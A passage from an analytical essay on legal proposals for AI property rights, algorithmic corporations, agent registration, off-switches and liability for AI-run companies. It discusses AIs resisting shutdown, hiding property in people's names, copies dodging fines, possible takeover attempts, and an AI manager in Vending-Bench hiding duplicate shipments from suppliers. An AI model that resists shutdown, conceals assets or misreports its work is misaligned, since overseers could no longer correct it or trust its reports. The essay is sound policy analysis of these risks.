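Salib and Goldstein would rather grant the rights too early than too late, ideally as soon as AI systems can use them to their own benefit. AI systems may not be able to do this yet, and Salib and Goldstein mention a chatbot that a customer talked into giving 80% off an £8,000 order. They expect that people would unite to withdraw the rights if the policy failed, perhaps after an AI had tried and failed to take over. That seems plausible after a dramatic attack, but less so if AI systems slowly acquire property while obeying every law, because withdrawing their rights may never seem urgent.

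### How fast AI wealth could overtake human wealth

Suppose AI systems own 1% of all wealth and people own the other 99%. Human wealth grows 3% a year, and AI wealth grows at a faster rate g. The AI share passes half after

years = ln(99) ÷ ln((1 + g) ÷ 1.03)

That is about 70 years if g is 10% and about 20 years if it is 30%. All the rates are invented. The table also gives the results with a 50% tax on the AI systems' yearly gains, assuming governments spend the revenue, and with people owning a fixed share of the AI systems' wealth.

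| Policy | AI wealth grows 10% a year | AI wealth grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| No special rules | 70 years | 20 years |
| 50% tax on AI gains | 239 years | 42 years |
| People own 20% of AI wealth | 78 years | 22 years |
| People own 51% of AI wealth | Never | Never |

A tax would have to take 70% of the gains in the slower case, or 90% in the faster one, to keep the AI share at 1%. But a tax on the AI's gains also weakens its reason not to attack. If the tax takes half of the AI's gain from every trade, the AI needs 3,334 trades instead of 1,667 to match the value of an attack.

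Legislators could also cap the share of all wealth that AI systems may own. AI systems would reach a 10% cap after about 36 years at the slower rate and 10 years at the faster one. They would then have a strong reason to hide property in people's names. A separate limit for each AI would be easier to write into law but nearly useless, since a thousand copies with a limit of $1 million each could together own $1 billion.

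Human shareholding looks much more effective in the table, provided people own a majority. But legally owning the wealth would not guarantee that they controlled it, as with the pension fund whose board could no longer manage without its AI.

People become richer in both examples. When the AI systems overtake them, they are nearly eight times as rich as at the start in the slower case and 1.8 times as rich in the faster one. The danger is that the AI systems could by then outspend them on lobbying, lawsuits or weapons. The faster case may be unrealistic, because total wealth would be growing by about 17% a year at the crossover. If AI systems could sustain 30% growth only by winning business from people, human wealth would grow more slowly than 3% a year and the crossover would come sooner.

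### The Rights Monster

In *The Rights Monster* (2026), a working paper from November, neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Future of Life Institute president Anthony Aguirre argue that legal personhood for today's most advanced AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous". In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), Hoel predicts a substantial push for AI personhood soon from individuals, companies and AI systems themselves.

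Hoel and Aguirre argue in part that human-like rights require consciousness, that the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely, and that even a conscious system of this kind would lack the right sort of consciousness to be a person. They think the problem gets worse as AI systems become more like swarms. Salib and Goldstein can mostly set aside the argument about consciousness, because they want AI systems to have the rights of companies, which are not conscious. The point about swarms is harder to avoid, because a court has to know who signed a contract before enforcing it.

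The other part of the case applies directly to property. Hoel and Aguirre discuss the danger of losing control of AI and the prospect of "machine corporations". They recommend control by natural persons, registration and readable decisions. Under such rules, a human would have to be able to overrule the software running a vending company, and outsiders could find out why it had refused a refund.

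Real human control would remove the incentive that Salib and Goldstein rely on. If a person can cancel the AI's contracts and spend its money, the AI has little more to gain from trade than it has now. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether people can stay in control. An AI that people can control is low-power, and rights are not needed to keep it peaceful. But if people cannot stay in control, a law requiring human control may only result in someone signing whatever the AI decides.

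Hoel and Aguirre have the better argument about current systems. Salib and Goldstein themselves classify today's AI as low-power, and they expect rights for such systems to do little to reduce the danger of war. Their proposal is stronger for an AI that people have already failed to control, but by then it may be too late to build trust through trade. Registration and readable decisions would be useful under either approach.

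Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute says nobody knows whether taking money from an AI would deter it the way a fine deters a person. Salib and Goldstein would say that it does if the AI needs the money for its goals. But a fine might fail to deter an AI that expected a copy of itself to pursue the same goals with separate money.

Aguirre also appeared on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever* on 2 December. Whether the loss of control would be permanent depends partly on whether people could still switch off an AI that had rights.

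### An off-switch for an AI with rights

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Harari, Suleyman and Max Tegmark, the chairman of the Future of Life Institute, are among those who worry that AI rights would make an off-switch illegal. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (October 2026), Alexander and Simon reply that American law would allow an off-switch even for an AI with the fundamental rights of a human being.

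Alexander and Simon's argument depends on the difference between suspending an AI and deleting it. Suspension stores the AI's weights and current state so that it can later resume where it left off, while deletion is permanent. Courts already balance one person's rights against another's safety and require a fair procedure before the state takes away someone's liberty. Alexander and Simon conclude that these principles might create problems for a switch that deleted an AI, but would permit suspension in almost every situation where safety required it. Periodic or continual safety reviews would determine whether the AI could run.

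*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* argues that a government can dissolve any company it has created, including one run by AI, because companies, unlike humans, have no permanent right to exist. This answers the legal worry about the company-style rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, but the government would still need a separate power to suspend the software.

Alexander and Simon also think that rights could make an off-switch easier to use. They argue that most security professionals would rather bring in a cooperative suspect than defuse a minefield in a hailstorm, even though only the suspect has rights. An AI that expected to wake up with its property intact would have less reason to resist shutdown than one that expected deletion. Keeping its property would not reassure an AI whose goal had a deadline, or one that thought its suspension would never end.

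An agent that is attacking computers could also do a lot of damage before a court held a hearing. American law already lets officials act before a hearing in some emergencies, such as when they seize spoiled food, and a court could treat a dangerous AI the same way. But even an immediate order would not stop copies that officials could not find or that were running in countries that ignored it.

Salib and Goldstein do not want these rights for current language models or recommend building systems that would qualify. They call a ban on developing such systems a possible plan A and their own proposal a plan B. *Debatable AI Persons* likewise advises against creating an AI that may or may not be a person, because giving it full rights could sacrifice human lives for nothing, while denying it those rights could be a terrible wrong.

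If an AI that owned property were suspended, someone would have to manage its finances. The AI would still own its money and owe its debts, so that person would need the authority to pay its creditors and collect what others owed it. They would also have to pay for storing its weights. If the bill went unpaid and the storage company erased the weights, the AI would be deleted without a court's approval.

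## The algorithmic corporation: human-owned companies run by AI

A court that enforced an AI system's property rights would have to know which of its copies owned what, and Salib and Goldstein did not settle how to count the copies. With Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, they have proposed a type of company that would make the counting easier, called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *How to Count AIs*). Humans would own the A-corp, AI systems would run it, and it would own the property.

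### Thin and thick identity

The article opens with a story set in 2030, in which someone lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults models from other companies and finishes in twenty minutes. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the network has been running partly through a defence contractor's routers. The AIs that probed the routers no longer exist, and nobody admits to having sent the copy named in the logs.

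Thin identity links each AI action to a human who may have to answer for it. People who run agents have some reason to keep that link vague, because it exposes them to lawsuits. Starting another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing a human identity.

Even a clear link between an agent and a human may not help much. The human may be dead, abroad or broke, or may have taken every reasonable care without foreseeing what the agent would do. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a murder by a shop employee. If the law could punish only the shop, the employee would be best placed to prevent the murder but would have no legal reason to. They therefore want penalties that an AI itself would try to avoid. These require thick identity, which means sorting AI systems into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals.

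They explain the difficulty with a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame whenever Betty breaks the law, and Betty does not care about Anna, Betty will keep breaking it. But if the twins only want one of them to succeed, and do not mind which, punishing just one will not deter them. Anna might even confess to Betty's crimes, or give Betty her savings before a court can seize them. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. Copies of an AI model could resemble either pair, and nobody can yet reliably determine a model's goals from its weights.

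### How an A-corp would work

Suppose that Rosa, the founder with the vending machines, puts them into an A-corp with $10,000:

1. Rosa registers the company and goes on record as its owner.
2. She gives an AI manager the company's secret key. The registry publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the company's signature.
3. The manager issues digital passes to other AIs. One AI may order up to $500 of stock a day, while another may read the sales figures but spend nothing.
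4. A supplier's software checks each pass against the registry in a fraction of a second. An order for $3,000 of snacks fails the check.
5. Anything that carries a valid signature counts as the company's act. The company cannot argue that a junior AI exceeded its instructions.

This would provide thin identity, because a victim could trace a signature to the company and investigators could trace the company to Rosa. Arbel and colleagues would give her limited liability, partly to encourage people to register. Courts could still make Rosa pay if she had ordered the wrongdoing, mixed her own money with the company's or left the company with too little money.

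It is less clear how public the owner's name would be. The article calls for a public record of every change of ownership, as with land, but also says a supplier would not ordinarily need to know who the owner is.

### Why the AI manager would guard the money

Thick identity should then develop without anyone examining the AIs. Any AI with a goal needs resources, especially computing power, and in this system it would hold them through an A-corp. An AI manager that gave the key to the wrong AI could lose everything it needs for its goal. It could not sue to get the money back, because the law would not recognise it as separate from the company.

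In the article's example, one copy of a model holds the company's key and has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul, while another copy has instructions to book one to Copenhagen instead. If the first copy shares the key, the second may spend the money on the Copenhagen flight. It is safer for the first to let the second book only the car to the airport, and to give it more authority if it proves reliable. The second may accept this because it cannot pay for anything without a company. The first could safely share the full key with a copy that also wanted to book Istanbul, provided that neither cared which of them made the booking.

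Some managers will make mistakes, such as giving full control to two AIs with opposing goals. Each AI then has a reason to spend the money before the other does, and soon the company cannot pay for the computing that runs them. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to be those whose leading AIs share the same goals. A fine would then hurt the AIs best able to prevent the next offence, because they need money to pursue those goals. The tendency of AIs to seek resources such as money, whatever their goals, is called instrumental convergence. It is usually a reason to fear AI systems, but here it would give courts some power over them.

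The argument for keeping rivals out is plausible if the AIs are good at judging each other. But it does not explain why AIs with the *same* goals would stay in one company, and limited liability gives them a reason to spread out. A hundred copies with a shared goal do not mind which of them succeeds. If each runs its own A-corp, the law treats them as unrelated, so a court can bankrupt one company while the other 99 carry on.

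### Registration by level

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes three levels of registration for AI agents. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration creates a new kind of legal object with defined attributes and offers legal protections to encourage people to sign up. Full registration also requires a surety bond and, for resolving disputes, a Ricardian contract, which both people and software can read.

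A surety bond is a third party's promise to pay, up to a fixed amount, if the company does not. The guarantor can normally claim the money back from the company. Werbach proposes that companies post the bond through a program on a blockchain, which might let a victim collect without the agent's cooperation.

Werbach expects registration to give insurers the information they need, and the resulting insurance market to sustain the system without a government mandate. Arbel and colleagues think the law will eventually have to require registration. A supplier can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but a pedestrian hit by a car that such an agent is driving had no choice. Money launderers may prefer untraceable agents, and some honest businesses would rather not ask whether an agent is registered. The mandate would require agents to show credentials and businesses to check them, and businesses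 that didn't check might share liability. Arbel and colleagues would also avoid blockchains, because ordinary software can check permissions and they want agents to be identifiable.

Their case for mandatory registration is stronger, because the operators of the most harmful agents have the most to gain from staying unregistered. But businesses would need some way to recognise an agent that poses as a human customer. Perplexity is a well-known company, yet its shopping Assistant did not identify itself to Amazon.

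Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a scheme, needing no new legislation, in which each agent would carry a number, much like a car's number plate. A registry would record the person responsible for the agent, but a supplier would see only the number unless the transaction called for more. The three doubt that accountability requires legal personhood, and warn that people could use personhood to shift liability onto an agent. The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would have the standards agency NIST identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity and registration status, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

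Delaware has proposed something closer to an A-corp. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, describe an "artificial intelligence company" that an AI agent would manage from day to day. Its single owner, either a person or another entity, would have to keep it adequately funded. An owner who failed to do so or used the company for fraud would lose protection from its debts. The companies would operate only within a supervised 30-month trial. They would have to keep logs and tell customers about the trial, and officials could suspend them.

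The trial would at least produce evidence about how such companies behave. How well it protected victims would depend on how much funding the state considered adequate.

### Zucca's objection

In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank asks who pays when an AI entity causes harm. Zucca worries that such entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many of them.

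Suppose an owner has 100 agents and $1 million. If one company holds them all, someone harmed by one agent can claim against the whole million. If the owner splits the agents and money equally among 100 companies, the victim can claim against only $10,000. A rule requiring at least $10,000 per company would not change this. With five agents in each company, the victim could still claim against only $50,000.

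A New York taxi owner used the same method long before AI. He had ten companies, each with two cabs and the legal minimum of $10,000 in liability insurance. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), the state's highest court held that having so little insurance did not by itself make him personally liable to an injured pedestrian.

Arbel and colleagues expect registration fees and capital requirements to discourage splitting, and note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to talk to its customers. But AT&T would have to pay people to do the accounting for all those subsidiaries, whereas AI could do that work for very little.

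Zucca also worries that many entities may run on the same model, so one defect could make them all cause harm at once. The table uses invented amounts to compare what victims could collect if one company caused $1 million of damage with what they could collect if a shared defect made 100 companies each cause that much. Every company has $10,000, and each row adds one protection to that money.

| Protection | One company liable: $1 million of harm | Shared defect: $100 million of harm |
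|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $1 million |
| One owner's 100 companies answer for each other | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each company has a $100,000 bond | $110,000 | $11 million |
| All share an insurer with $3 million to pay claims | $1 million | $4 million |
| The developer owes 5% of what the companies cannot pay | $59,500 | $5.95 million |
| The developer owes everything the companies cannot pay | $1 million | $100 million |

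The last two rows assume that the model was at fault and that its developer can pay. Zucca's remedy of making the companies liable for each other solves the splitting problem but gives victims of the shared defect no extra help. The bonds cover 10% of the harm in both cases, but a guarantor that had issued all 100 would owe $10 million at once.

Insurance works well only when the companies fail separately. If each of 100 companies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 million in harm in a given year, a premium of $1,000 covers its average cost, and an insurer with $3 million will almost never run short. If a shared defect has the same chance of causing that harm at all 100 companies at once, the average yearly total is still $100,000, but the insurer would owe $100 million in the year it happens.

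Capital rules can fail to cover this risk. European insurers generally have to hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years, or all but one year in 200. In this example, $1 million would meet that standard for the separate failures. The shared defect would require no capital because it is expected less than once in 200 years. Cutting its probability to 1 in 10,000 would reduce expected harm by $90,000 a year but leave the capital requirement unchanged, so the rule would not reward the improvement. Zucca wants regulators to judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether firms stay solvent.

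The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns that flaws in widely used models could cause simultaneous losses across industries and countries (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*). Allen (2026) warns in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers are pulling back from AI, and proposes four policies to help the United States develop a robust AI insurance market. Without such a market, many A-corps might be unable to find insurance even if the law required them to buy it.

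### Making the developer pay

The model's developer is often the only firm that can fix a shared defect. Zucca compares the arrangement to a bank that bundles loans and sells them to investors. Such banks generally must keep at least 5% of the risk so that they lose money if the loans go bad. People harmed by AI entities are in the investors' position, but they never agreed to the risk or priced it.

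A 5% share would not be enough here. Suppose the developer could cut the defect's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 for $50,000 a year. Society would gain $90,000, but a developer liable for 5% of the unpaid harm would save less than $4,500 and would skip the work. A fix costing $85,000 would still be worth doing, but the developer would have a financial reason to do it only if it bore more than 95% of the unpaid harm. Zucca concludes that developers should bear nearly all the loss that the companies using their models cannot pay. If nobody can observe how much safety work a developer does, the developer should owe the full harm its defects cause.

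Developers would also need enough capital to pay. A large AI firm could probably find $100 million, but a small group that released its model for free might not. And developers would argue that the companies' instructions had caused the harm. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks support holding developers financially responsible under existing law. But there are few precedents for dividing liability between a developer and the business that uses its model.

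### What the human owner would control

An A-corp would keep AI systems from owning anything, but it would not limit how much property they could manage. It would also give them enforceable contracts and easier access to credit, which ownerless agents lack. AI systems would probably control more wealth as a result, and courts and tax authorities would be able to find it.

An AI could use an A-corp to save up for a later attack, just as it could use the property rights Salib and Goldstein propose. Arbel and colleagues answer that such an AI would seek resources anyway, in less visible ways. They also expect other A-corps to help stop a rogue one, because A-corps profit from legal order. Such help seems less likely if copies of the same model run most A-corps.

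In response to the worry about gradual disempowerment, they argue that the profits from automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies, whereas voters could tax A-corps or let them grow only after they had earned a record of trustworthiness. Registration would help, because a legislature can hardly limit AI-managed wealth without knowing where it is. Hadfield and colleagues also suggest limiting agents' access to payment systems. They recognise that strict limits could drive agents to cryptocurrency, and suggest that developers train models to refuse to use it unless a person explicitly tells them to.

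Rosa's ownership would still be worth something if she could not follow the AI manager's decisions. She could take the profits or sell the company without understanding how the manager chose suppliers. She could also close it, but only if the law let her replace the secret key without the manager's cooperation. Knowing when to step in would be harder, because a rising bank balance could mean that the manager negotiates well or that it hides duplicate shipments from suppliers, as Grok 4.7 did in Vending-Bench.

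Her ignorance might even protect her, because Arbel and colleagues would mainly hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. This gives an owner a reason not to look too closely. Regular outside audits would reduce that temptation, although an auditor using the same model as the manager might miss the same problems.

Rosa's rights also conflict with the manager's incentives. If she takes out all the profits, an AI with goals of its own has less reason to protect the company's money. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner might let the AI spend part of the money on those goals, as a kind of salary. If the company makes $30,000 and Rosa leaves $3,000 for the manager to spend as it likes, the AI has something close to wealth of its own. The money would still legally belong to the company, so an unpaid supplier could claim it.
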